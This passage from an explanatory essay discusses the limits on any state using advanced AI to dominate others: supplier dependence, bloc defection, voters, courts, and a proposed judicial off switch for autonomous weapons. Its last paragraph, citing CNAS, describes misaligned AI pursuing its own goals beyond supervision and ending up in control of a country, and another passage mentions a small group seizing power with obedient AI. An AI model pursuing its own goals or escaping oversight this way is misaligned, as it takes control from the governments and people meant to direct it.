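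Allies would also make this harder for the leader. The United States cannot make advanced chips without foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print them. Members of a bloc that set out to leave everyone else behind would also worry about being left behind next. Forethought describes a world of 100 equally rich people in which 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, but a member that thought it might be among the 25 would have reason to share technology with outsiders.

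Voters and courts could object too. Cutting other democracies off from trade would make Americans poorer and offend many of them. Amodei wants fully autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch that judges control, because he thinks neither governments nor companies can safely hold this much power alone. Such checks would make it harder for a president to dominate the world, but they would also make American promises easier to believe, because a president could not easily break them alone. Forethought notes that a small group that seized power using obedient AI could coordinate much better. Foreign governments would have less reason to trust such a group, though.

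The leader also needs its AI to follow instructions. CNAS counts large-scale misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, among the ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. The danger is greatest for the most ambitious uses, because they are the hardest to supervise. A government can check a model's work on a new drug before anyone takes it, but it cannot review every decision of an AI that is running an occupied country or fighting a war at machine speed. If that AI has goals of its own, it may end up controlling the country instead of either government.
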